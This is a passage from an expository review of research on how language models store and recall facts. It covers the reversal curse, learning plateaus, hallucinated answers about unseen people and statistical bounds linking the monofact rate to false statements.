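*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* examines what mixed training changes inside a model. The researchers taught fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people to three pretrained models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Pythia and Qwen3. In two-stage training, a model learned the biographies first and then questions about 5,000 of the people. In mixed training, it received both in random order. With both methods, the models stored the biographies and learned the answers they were trained on. On questions about the other 5,000 people, models given mixed training scored more than 38 points higher.

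The researchers compared the model's internal state just before it stated a fact in a biography with its state just before it answered a question about the same fact. When the two states were similar enough, the model usually answered correctly. In the Llama model, the states for a person's occupation were similar enough for 76% of the held-out people after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training.

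*Understanding Fact Recall* then trained a linear classifier to read the answers from the states that questions produce. When the language model had been trained in two stages, this classifier could read many facts from the biography states that it couldn't read from the question states. So the model had these facts in a usable form while completing a biography, but not when answering a question. The paper presents this as causal evidence. The result locates the failure, but a stronger causal test would be to replace the state after the question with the one from the biography and check whether the model then answers correctly.

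The difference begins during training. Each training example calls for a change to the model's internal state. In mixed training, a biography and its matching question called for changes in nearly the same direction for people whose facts the model later recalled correctly. The cosine similarity was about 0.8 to 1, where 1 means the same direction. In two-stage training, the two directions diverged sharply while the model learned the biographies. They became more similar when the questions began, but their similarity stayed below 0.7.

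The same result appears when the input is shortened. A classifier received either the full biography up to the occupation or just a name and the words that introduce the occupation, such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". With the short input, it kept 81.6% of its full-text accuracy on the mixed-training model, but only 47.8% on the two-stage model. A question contains only a name and a kind of fact, so a model that needs more than that will have trouble answering it.

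### From the attributes back to the name

Rewording and shuffling solve the problem for questions that start from the name, but not for questions that ask for it. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li gave models a person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and asked for the person's first name. They trained the models on these questions for half of the people and tested them on the other half.

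Accuracy was close to zero when the question gave a person's attributes and asked for the name. Mixed training did not help, nor did five shuffled biographies with the full name at the start of every sentence. Scores improved only when the researchers rewrote the pretraining biographies to put some attributes before the first mention of the name, as in "The person was born on October 2, 1996", followed by a sentence naming Anya Briar Forger. But the model had then already seen the facts in the order the question requires.

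Berglund and colleagues found the same failure independently, and most researchers know it by the title of their paper, *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another set of 30 put the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third set presented each fact in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements can be reversed.

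After fine-tuning on all three sets, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results on new prompts:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly due to scoring, since the model has to reproduce a whole description exactly. The zeros are harder to explain that way. Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct name after reading the description, and it was no higher than for a random name from the training data. If the model had learned a weak link from the description to the name, that probability should have been higher, even if the model never answered correctly.

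Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama models behaved the same way, as did models trained on a much larger dataset. Models can easily work out "B is A" when "A is B" appears in the prompt, but training on "A is B" does not teach them "B is A".

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes training on text whose segments run in the opposite order, including a version that keeps names intact. This reduced the problem and in some cases removed it. Like Allen-Zhu and Li's rewritten biographies, it works by showing the model the other order.

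### Is this failed extraction or a different kind of storage?

Suppose a model can name Forger's university only when given the sentences that came before it in training. The fact is stored, so a wrong answer to a question about it is an extraction failure, with two possible causes. The model might link the name to the university in a way the question doesn't activate, or it might have no usable link from the name, only one from the birth date and birth city.

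If the model links Forger's name to the university, a probe given only the name should usually find the university. Training the model to answer questions about other people should also enable it to answer the one about Forger, since it lacks only the connection between questions and facts. If the link doesn't exist, the probe should do little better than guessing, and training on questions about other people should hardly help. The model would need more training on Forger, or a change in how it stores everyone's facts.

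For the basic version of bioS, the evidence strongly favours the second explanation. The probes found almost no information about most attributes at the person's name, and learning the answers for 50,000 people barely helped the model answer questions about the other 50,000.

The first explanation holds in another experiment. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught models invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless token and an answer. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", the token [X] stood for "mother", but nothing in the training text gave it that meaning. After 20 passes over 100 such facts for each of five relations, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered ordinary prompts correctly 36% of the time. After one more pass over half of the facts, now written as ordinary questions in a single wording, its accuracy on the other half was 76%.

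In the most extreme case, the second stage contained just one fact about a book's author, in one wording. The model could then answer questions with that wording about the other 99 books, and 76% of questions with new wordings. One example can't have taught it 99 other authors, so it must have stored them already, and the example connected the question to them.

Wu and colleagues probably succeeded where Allen-Zhu and Li failed because their model could predict the answer in each bare fact only from the name and the token. In the fixed biographies, the model could also use other attributes that came before the answer. The token was needed too, since models that memorised names and answers without it did not generalise to questions. A model seems able to answer a question from a stored fact only if the fact includes both the name and something that corresponds to the relation the question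 asks about.

In bioS, however, each biography begins with the person's name. A model that can continue the text from there should be able to write the birth date, use it to write the birth city, and use both to write the university. The name therefore leads to the university only through several sentences that a short answer leaves out. Letting the model recite the biography before it answers would test this directly. If that worked, a prompt that starts from the name could retrieve the fact, even though a probe finds no direct link.

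Part 3.2 shows that such intermediate steps can matter a lot. Even when a model could give a full birth date, such as October 2, 1996, it sometimes failed to give the year on its own, because the month and day always came first in training. In another test, the researchers gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary rank and asked which of two people had the higher-ranked one. The models could name people's majors almost perfectly. Yet after training on 50,000 people, a model that answered directly was right 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, while one that first wrote down both majors was right 99.6% of the time. These wrong answers are misrecalls too, but the remedy is to let the model write more before it answers.

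Reverse questions are a harder case. Berglund and colleagues found no increase in the probability of the correct name for these questions, which suggests that training in one direction creates no usable link in the other. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in a very simple one-layer model. Trained only on statements like "Alice's husband is Bob", the model gives every possible wife of Bob the same score.

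Their remedy is to add statements that contain no information about who is married to whom, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". To see why this could help, imagine a model that is just a table of scores for one couple:

| | Score for answering "Alice" | Score for answering "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Input "Alice" | 1 | 1 |
| Input "Bob" | x | 1 |

The marriage statement requires the 1 at the top right, and the two identity statements require the 1s on the diagonal. Nothing in the training data determines x, the link from Bob back to Alice. But in the setting of the proof, training favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that tends to be lower for tables with a simple, repetitive structure. For x between 0 and 1, the norm of this table is

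√(x² − 2x + 5)

It is about 2.24 when x = 0 and falls to 2 when x = 1. Filling in the reverse link makes the table simpler, so training fills it in. The full proof covers many couples and shows that the correct name gets the highest score. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which ordinary pretraining may achieve only roughly. On real text, Ma and colleagues found that a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters scored about 50% on reverse questions with the added statements and nearly zero without them.

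This and a result from Wu and colleagues undermine the claim in Part 3.2 that models which write from left to right cannot answer reverse questions unless they saw the facts in reverse order. After their model had memorised facts about mothers by rote, Wu and colleagues trained it on the reverse relation for some of the pairs. Its accuracy on reverse questions rose from 0 to 26%, compared with 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, they used only 100 pairs, while Allen-Zhu and Li used 100,000 people.

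A model that learns to answer in both directions may be storing the fact twice, once for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied two training methods that hide words and make the model fill them in, so that it sometimes has to predict a name from what follows. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data, models trained with these methods answered 86.4% and 45.0% of reverse questions correctly. When the researchers never hid the name, so that the models never had to predict it from what follows, accuracy on reverse questions dropped to 0% in every dataset where they could run this test.

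Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse. If the model stored one fact and used it both ways, the two states should have been closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts, or the step from one to the other should have been recognisable. The states were far apart. For one method, a linear classifier could not tell the step to the reversed fact from a step to an unrelated fact. For the other, it mostly could not tell it from a step to another fact about the same person. A linear classifier could have missed a more complicated connection, but the simplest explanation is that the model stores the fact and its reverse separately.

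If a model stores the link from name to description separately from the link from description to name, training in one direction would give it only one of them. The fact still counts as stored, even for someone who knows only the description. With 30 invented celebrities, that person could ask the model about each name and note which one produces "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". This finds the name whenever the model can give the description from the name. A wrong name in answer to the reverse question is therefore a misrecall, although rewording that question is unlikely to correct it.

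## When does a model start inventing answers about people it never saw?

A model that has learned nothing about individuals can still answer questions about them, but it has no information that favors one university over another. Zucchet and colleagues found that, during pretraining, their model began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen at about the same time as it began to learn correct facts about the people in its training data.

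The standard run uses 64,000 invented people and 16,000 training steps. Each step trains the 44-million-parameter model on 128 biographies, so the model sees about 32 biographies of each person over the whole run. A program writes each biography with new wording, shuffles its sentences so the model can't rely on a fixed order, and repeats the person's full name in every sentence. Loss is measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the no-knowledge baseline for this dataset is about 6.8 nats per attribute.

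### Two drops and a plateau

In a very short first phase, the model learns how common each value is. By the end, it predicts a city after "is a native of", with probabilities based on how often each city appears, and its loss matches the no-knowledge baseline. The loss stays there for a long second phase, during which the model gets almost no attributes right. In the third phase, the loss drops below the baseline as the model learns which values belong to which people.

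The plateau could have two causes. The parameters may have reached a saddle point, where small adjustments hardly improve the predictions. Or the model may need several biographies of the same person before it can associate the values with the name. Zucchet and colleagues varied the population from 4,000 to 256,000 people and found that the length of the plateau grows almost in proportion. When the population doubles, each person appears half as often but the plateau lasts almost twice as long, so each person still appears about the same number of times before it ends. They take this as support for the second explanation, although both could be true.

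The three phases also appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network, which carries information along the text without attention.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a simplified one-layer model goes through a similar plateau. It learns to use the relation in a question, such as "capital", before it learns to use the subject, such as "France". One of their experiments had four relations with eight possible answers each. The loss started near ln 32 (3.47 nats), the loss from guessing at random among all 32 answers. It levelled off at ln 8 (2.08 nats), the loss from guessing among the eight answers of the right kind, and later fell to zero.

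Nichani and colleagues call this plateau the "hallucination" stage, because a model asked for the capital of France would name a random capital. Zucchet and colleagues use "hallucination" for confident errors, which come later. Both kinds of answer are inventions. A model that has to answer during the plateau will invent a university even for people who have appeared several times in its training data, but without giving any one university a much higher probability than the others.

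### What forms during the plateau

The loss hardly moves during the plateau, but the model is changing. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that it was developing the attention patterns it needs to look up facts. An attention pattern is a set of weights that determines how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. They tested the idea with a method they call attention patching:

1. Train a reference model and save copies of it at several points, from before the first step to the last.
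2. Start a second model from the same initial parameters.
3. Feed the same biographies to the second model and to one of the saved copies. In every layer, replace the second model's attention patterns with those of the copy.
4. Train the second model while the copy stays fixed, and record how quickly the loss falls.
5. Start again with another saved copy and compare the results.

The second model learned without a plateau when it was given the reference model's attention patterns from after its plateau. Patterns from earlier copies generally helped less, and most of the improvement came during the reference model's plateau. However, patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended less to names and more to the words that indicate the kind of attribute. A model can learn from those words how common each value is, but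 they don't identify the person.

Earlier research suggests how a trained model recalls facts about a person. An early attention layer combines the parts of a name at its last word. Feed-forward layers then use the combined name to retrieve what the model has stored about the person. When the model is about to state an attribute, a late attention layer picks out the relevant information and carries it to that position. Until the late layer can do this, learning is slow, because an error about Anya Briar Forger's university spreads adjustments over many irrelevant words and barely changes how the model processes her name.

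The patching experiment is good causal evidence that poor attention patterns slow learning, because better patterns alone remove the plateau. It doesn't show that the patterns form this particular mechanism. Zucchet and colleagues support that claim with the finding that attention from the attribute to the name rises throughout the plateau. This is only a correlation, and attention weights don't show what information passes between the two positions.

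Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found a similar division of labour using random sequences of 100 zeros and ones. They trained one-layer models on 100,000 sequences, then on a new set, and the models forgot the old one. They then restored the feed-forward layers from before the switch but kept the later attention layer. The combined model predicted the old sequences better than chance, which suggests that the feed-forward layers held the memories and that the attention layer could work with either set.

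The attention layer also handled sequences it had not been trained on. A linear classifier could use its output to tell 1,000 new sequences apart with more than 80% accuracy. Models also memorised the second set faster than the first, and the largest one-layer model learned some new sequences after a single exposure. If names work the same way, a new name passes through the lookup mechanism much as a familiar one does, even though the model has stored nothing under it.

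### A few frequent people shorten the plateau

If the mechanism works for any name, a model should be able to develop it by reading about a small group of people. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making some people appear more often than others. The probability that a biography is about person number i is proportional to i^(−α). When α is 0, everyone is equally common. When α is 0.7 and there are 64,000 people, the most common person appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest.

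The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. Higher values lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people. This partly explains why celebrity biographies made other people's facts easier to extract in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out the effect mathematically for a toy model that has to find the one relevant item in a sequence and learn how to transform it. Each item is a list of d numbers, and with probability p the relevant item is always the same one. Compared with no repetition, the plateau is shorter by a factor of about

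√(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64 and p = 0.25, this is about 2.1, so the plateau is a little under half as long. The model quickly learns to transform the repeated item, which makes it useful to attend to the right position. Better attention then speeds up learning about everything else.

Uneven exposure becomes a disadvantage after the plateau, because the model rarely sees the less common people. Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone equally avoids this. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way got 94.9% of the attributes right. Zucchet and colleagues found that training on fewer people did not work as well. A model trained on only 83,000 people got 97.7% of their attributes right, but that is about 63% of the attributes of all 128,000.

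### How the loss reveals confident invention

Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on 16,000 people it had not seen in training. Shortly after the plateau, as the loss for seen people fell below the no-knowledge baseline, the loss for unseen people rose above it. Lack of knowledge alone would have left the loss at the baseline, so the model must have been favouring particular values without good reason.

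Suppose there are only four universities, all equally common. A model that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a loss of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats, for every person. Another model gives 0.9 to an arbitrary university and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three. Its favourite is right a quarter of the time, so its average loss is

0.25 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.75 × (−ln 0.033) ≈ 2.58 nats

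Both models would name the right university 25% of the time, so they have the same accuracy but different losses. The same confidence can be justified for people the model has seen. If the model's top answer is right 90% of the time, the average loss is only 0.43 nats.

Zucchet and colleagues also measured the model's confidence directly. On average, the model gave its top choice a lower probability for unseen people than for seen people, and spread the remaining probability more widely. So it reacts differently to unfamiliar names, but not enough to bring its loss back to the baseline. These are averages, so the model may still answer very confidently about some unseen people.

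The high loss doesn't prove that the model's answers depend on the name. In the example, a model that gave "Oxford" a probability of 0.9 for every unknown person would also have a loss of 2.58 nats. To rule this out, researchers would have to check whether the model gives different answers for different unseen people.

### Why does an unknown name get a definite answer?

One possible reason is that the model sees few unfamiliar names during training. After 2,500 steps of the standard run, each person has appeared five times on average, and fewer than 1% have not appeared at all. From then on, almost every name in the training text has appeared before, so training rewards confident answers about familiar people and hardly ever penalises confident answers about new ones.

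However, Zucchet and colleagues report that gradually adding new people to the population had no significant effect on the measures of confidence. This is evidence against lack of practice being the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule that out. Each person is new only once, so the penalty may be too rare to matter.

The way the model stores facts may be another reason. Nichani and colleagues describe a feed-forward memory that compares the name in the question with every stored name. In a simplified form, the score for a value v is

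score(v) = sum of (similarity between the two names)^k, over all stored people with value v

Some value almost always has the highest score, even when no stored name matches. Suppose an unseen person is called Anya Briar Foster. Her name has a similarity of 0.6 to that of Anya Briar Forger, who in this example studied at MIT, and 0.3 to each of the names of three people who studied at Oxford. All other similarities are zero.

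| k | Score for MIT | Score for Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.081 |

When k is 1, the three weak matches together outweigh the strong one, and the answer is Oxford. When k is 3, the strong match outweighs the others, and the answer for Foster is MIT, Forger's university. For a question about Forger, her own entry would add 1 to the score for MIT for any k. The lower scores for Foster fit the lower confidence that Zucchet and colleagues measured for unseen people. But Nichani and colleagues designed this memory to prove how many facts a network can store, and a trained language model may work differently.

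### Borrowing from someone with a similar name

If the model answers "MIT" because it confuses Foster with Forger, the answer is still an invention, since the model has stored nothing about Foster, even though it has correctly recalled Forger's university. If the model had stored Foster's true university but gave Forger's instead, the answer would be a misrecall. Confusing two names could thus cause both kinds of error, and the answer alone would not show which one had occurred.

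Similar names are common enough for this to matter. Zucchet and colleagues draw names from lists of 900 first names, 900 middle names and 1,000 surnames. With 64,000 seen people, about one in five unseen people would share two of their three names with at least one seen person.

In the closest existing test, Wang and colleagues linked surnames to attributes with an adjustable strength ρ. As ρ rose, answers about unseen people increasingly matched the value linked to the surname, both in models trained from scratch and in a fine-tuned SmolLM2. The answers therefore depend on the name, at least when names carry information. But many people with the same surname shared the value, so the models could have learned a general rule without copying the value from a particular person.

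Wang and colleagues also created nearly ideal material for a direct test. They took 2,000 people from the pretraining data, changed only their middle names to make new people, and asked the model for the new people's birthplaces. They used the answers to evaluate methods of detecting hallucinations, but did not report how often the model gave the original person's birthplace. With 200 equally common cities, that would happen 0.5% of the time by chance, so a much higher rate would be easy to spot. A high rate could still mean that the model had learned to ignore middle names, since a first name and surname are usually enough to identify someone in such a dataset.

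Indirect evidence suggests that similar names share storage in a model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that teaching a model facts about invented entities with realistic names damaged its answers about real ones, while teaching it a million facts about random identifiers did almost no damage. This makes it more plausible that a model borrows from similar names when asked about an unknown one, but the experiment measured damage to existing facts, not the source of answers about unknown names.

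Lu and colleagues propose an explanation that doesn't require a similar name. For some relations, such as the one between a star and its constellation, a single linear map approximately converts a model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. The map produces an output even for a made-up star. Across 15 relations, four models invented answers more often when such a map fitted the relation well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't show that the map causes the inventions. The explanation also seems less suited to bioS-style biographies, where universities are assigned at random. A shared map could lead the model to universities in general, but it does little to explain why the model would choose a particular one.

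An answer could also combine several memories. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes memory systems in which stored patterns interfere and create new stable outputs that resemble the originals without matching any of them. In a language model, such a blend might still be a real university, and so be hard to distinguish from a value borrowed from one person.

Comparing several attributes could distinguish between these explanations. The university, major and employer that the model gives for Foster should all tend to match Forger's if the answers come from Forger, but there is no reason for all three to match the same person if they come from a blend or a general rule. Researchers would have to choose Forger because of her name, before seeing the answers, since with 200 universities, 100 majors and 64,000 people, about three people will match any given combination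 of university and major by chance.

To test for causation, one could change Forger's university in the training data, retrain the model and check whether its answer about Foster changes too. One would also have to retrain it on the original data, because answers about unknown people may vary between training runs even when the data stay the same. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data influence the answers about unseen people, and what makes two names similar to the model.

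## Does a model invent more when it sees most facts only once?

Nobody can list every fact that a training text left out, but a simple count gives an estimate of how often such facts would come up. The method is Alan Turing's, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a training text contains 10,000 observations of facts, and 3,000 of them are facts that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of one-time facts among the observations:

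3,000 / 10,000 = 30%

Another statement from the same source would have about a 30% chance of giving a fact that the text didn't contain.

To see why, consider what happens if we remove one of the 10,000 observations at random. The same fact will be missing from the other 9,999 only if it was observed just once, which happens 30% of the time. A new observation would come from the same source as the removed one, so it should also be unfamiliar about 30% of the time. This 30% is a probability rather than a share of all facts, so it could be spread over 5,000 unseen facts or 5 million.

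In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use this estimate to predict how often a model will state falsehoods. They call facts that appear only once monofacts, and their share of the observations the monofact rate. With 10,000 independent observations, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time, regardless of how common each fact is. More text doesn't necessarily lower the rate, because in many kinds of data a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows.

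### From unseen facts to false statements

The argument concerns facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as Kalai and Vempala's example that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. They consider a model that writes without a prompt and ask how often its statements are false.

Their result depends on a different kind of calibration from the one used for answers to questions. It compares the probability that the model makes a statement with how often that statement occurs in the source of the training text. Sort all plausible statements into groups, so that the model gives every statement in a group the same probability. For each group B, let g(B) be the model's total probability and p(B) the total probability in the source. In its simplest form,

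miscalibration = ½ × Σ |p(B) − g(B)|

A calibrated model has a miscalibration of zero. Three very crude models show what this requires when 30% of the probability lies on unseen facts and nearly all unseen statements are false:

| What the model does | Miscalibration | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a random fact from training every time | 30% | 0% |
| Repeats a random fact 70% of the time, otherwise makes a random unseen statement | 0% | almost 30% |
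| Picks any plausible statement at random | 0% | almost 100% |

A calibrated model has to give unseen statements at least about as much probability as they have in the source. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The full bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

share of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

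Here n is the number of training documents, and e^(−s) is the highest possible ratio of true to false statements. If δ = 0.05 and there are a million false statements for every true one in the example above, the third term is negligible and the last term is about 5.4 percentage points, so at least 24.6% of a perfectly calibrated model's statements are false. With only 364 false statements for every true one, as with birthdays, the third term lowers this minimum by another 16 points.

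The proof assumes that documents come independently from a source that doesn't change, and makes four assumptions about facts:

- Each document contains at most one fact. This mainly simplifies the notation.
- The training text contains no falsehoods, and every true statement has some chance of appearing in it.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency.

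The last assumption is the hardest to meet. If Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich on Tuesday, she probably didn't also eat soup somewhere else, so some unseen statements are less likely than others. Kalai and Vempala allow for this with a weaker assumption that no unseen statement is more than r times as likely as the average one. The third term of the bound is then multiplied by r.

The second model in the table comes from their paper, where it shows that no much higher bound could hold in general.

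### Other errors, and models that may abstain

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 from arbitrary facts to errors of any kind. They turn a language model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training source, and half are random errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then

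error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / possible errors) − miscalibration

Miscalibration here is a weaker notion that compares the model with the source only on the total probability of the statements the classifier accepts. The inequality also covers errors on tasks that follow rules, such as counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". More examples or a better model can reduce such errors because there is a rule to learn, whereas an unseen birthday follows no rule.

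Another version of the analysis adds questions and abstention. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and the training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes contains "I don't know" instead. The monofact rate becomes the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the text, divided by the number of training examples. If it is 20% for birthdays, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always abstains makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated if the training text usually gives the answer.

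This version needs far more data before it guarantees anything. One of its correction terms is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This term is about 90 percentage points with 10,000 examples, which leaves no useful bound, and falls to about 1.5 points with 100 million.

### Film credits and a model with almost no context

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the prediction by varying the monofact rate. Their first models were bigram models, which choose each item based on the one directly before it, using counts from the training data. Each fact was a film entry from IMDb with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year.

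To set how often the model would see each true entry, they copied each one a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. Changing the distribution's shape produced anything from heavy repetition to almost none. They then drew 10,000 entries at random from the copies, putting each one back before the next draw, and trained a model on them. The model generated 10,000 entries, and they counted any that weren't in the full set of true entries as false.

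As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, false output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of one half is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably between kinds of models and data, so they draw only qualitative conclusions.

The rise may have a second cause, the number of different films in the sample. In a sample of fixed size, fewer monofacts also means fewer different films. For example, 10,000 entries with no monofacts contain at most 5,000 different films, because each film appears at least twice. A bigram model predicts each item only from the one before it, so it can start with one film and finish with another, and a more varied sample gives it more films to mix up. Repeating the test with the number of different films held constant would separate the two effects.

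In another experiment, Miao and Kearns kept the monofact rate fixed and changed the calibration. They took a trained bigram model and counted some of its training examples one extra time. Doing this for 312 of 5,000 examples, about 6%, halved false output in some cases. The effect was largest when the monofact rate was high. It disappeared when they repeated all the examples, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

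Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 2,000 true statements about people, foods and places in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. The benefit was smaller, as extra copies of some examples reduced false output only modestly and unevenly. The researchers also added random noise to the counts, as some methods of protecting private data do. This made the model less calibrated too, but false output rose steadily with the amount of noise. Miscalibration lowers the minimum share of falsehoods, but whether the actual share falls depends on which statements gain probability. Extra copies shift probability towards facts from training, while noise can shift it towards combinations that never occurred.

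### Invented biographies and trained transformers

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, which are transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They used 10,000 invented biographies as training data, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Each biography gave a name and six facts, such as a birth date and an employer.

The experiments measured how often the model produced false biographies when writing freely, and how often its most likely completion was wrong when it was given the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "birthday is". A lower monofact rate (the share of facts seen only once in training) reduced both kinds of error and made learning faster. But with ordinary training, completions kept getting more accurate while false output in free writing stayed high.

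Repeating examples had mixed results. The researchers trained the smaller T5 model on data with a monofact rate of about 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. False output fell by roughly 40%, while the accuracy of completions stayed about the same as before the repetition. A model trained without the repetition kept improving its completions, so repetition held back some improvement in accuracy, although Miao and Kearns describe the result as a gain without loss of accuracy.

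In both GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased false output. Repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%, and repetition at both stages had little effect. GPT-2 is closer in design to current chatbots than T5 is, so the 40% figure for T5 is a weak guide to what repetition would do for them. Repetition may also make the model bring up the repeated facts too often.

### When an unseen fact can be guessed

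If facts follow patterns, some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others, and a model can state new truths as well as new falsehoods. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to name materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. As this share rose, the models correctly named more materials that were added to the database after the training data ended.

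For one of the models, the researchers also tested materials they had held back from the original data. Correct new answers and false ones both increased with the share of combinations that appeared only once. If each of a model's new statements has a probability γ of being true, there are on average γ/(1 − γ) true statements for every false one, or one for one at γ = 0.5. If the model guesses a university at random from 300, γ is 1/300, so there are 299 false guesses for every true one.

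Uzunoglu and colleagues also controlled for variety, which is a problem in the film test. They kept the number of different combinations at 5,000 in every training set of 10,000 examples, and correct new answers still increased with the share of combinations that appeared only once. This makes it more plausible that facts seen only once matter in themselves, though the controlled test measured only correct answers, not false ones.

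### What the monofact rate says about memory

A model can remember everything it was taught and still produce as many falsehoods as the bound requires. The second model in the table of crude models stores every fact from its training text, including all 3,000 monofacts, so all its false statements are inventions about things it never saw. The monofact rate estimates how much the text left out, but it does not show whether a model will forget or misremember the facts that appear once.

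In the basic version of bioS, every fact appears once in the dataset, so the monofact rate is 100%. The model still stored nearly all of the facts because it went through the dataset hundreds of times. Further passes strengthen the model's memory but add no new observations from the source, so the monofact rate stays the same. Most of the model's wrong answers were extraction failures, which the bound doesn't cover.

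The original bound also doesn't apply to questions about a named person. A model that writes freely can avoid people it has stored little about, which it can't do when it has to answer a question about Anya Briar Forger. The version by Kalai and colleagues covers questions, but only as an average over questions distributed as they are in the training text. It gives no error rate for Forger, or for people who appear once.

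Some well-known errors probably have other causes. Kalai and Vempala expect most books and articles to appear several times in a large training text, for example in catalogues and on their authors' web pages, so the wrong titles that chatbots gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation probably don't come from one-time facts. Limited memory is another possible cause.

### Does the bound apply to models that aren't calibrated?

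The bound may be weaker for the models people mostly use, because these have gone through post-training, which can worsen calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. If a model's miscalibration exceeds its monofact rate, the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. It is hard to check whether this happens in a particular model, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure the kind of calibration the theorem requires, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this kind is computationally intractable to measure for many models.

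Kalai and colleagues accept that falsehoods are inevitable only for base models, meaning models before post-training. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would make no false statements. They argue that pretraining favours calibration, because if a model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements above their threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce its loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with little miscalibration of this kind.

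This argument relies on more than a low loss, because a model can predict text well without stating falsehoods at the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that writes only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It makes false statements less than 1% of the time, yet its loss is at most about 6.6 bits per document higher, a small increase for a long document.

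Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, offer a reply that doesn't assume calibration, which post-trained models may lack. They start from how often a model states something that was not in its training data. If unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, and very few are, then nearly everything new that the model states will be false, however well calibrated it is. It can avoid this only by repeating what it has seen or abstaining. The argument still assumes that the model cannot tell likely unseen statements from unlikely ones. That is reasonable for randomly assigned universities, but the materials experiment shows that it fails when facts follow patterns.

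Losing calibration doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful either. If post-training rewards guessing, it could move probability towards false answers, as noise did in the bigram test. A post-trained model could state falsehoods more or less often than its monofact rate suggests, and the only way to find out is to check its statements.

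## What errors does limited memory cause?

The monofact bound would hold even for a model that remembered its entire training text. Real models have a fixed number of parameters, which limits how many facts they can store, however often those facts appear in training. Experiments with invented biographies give a rough estimate of this limit. Separate theoretical work examines which errors a model should make when there are more facts than it can store.

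### How many facts fit into a model?

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measure knowledge in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so specifying one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. For a person in bioS, the count is:

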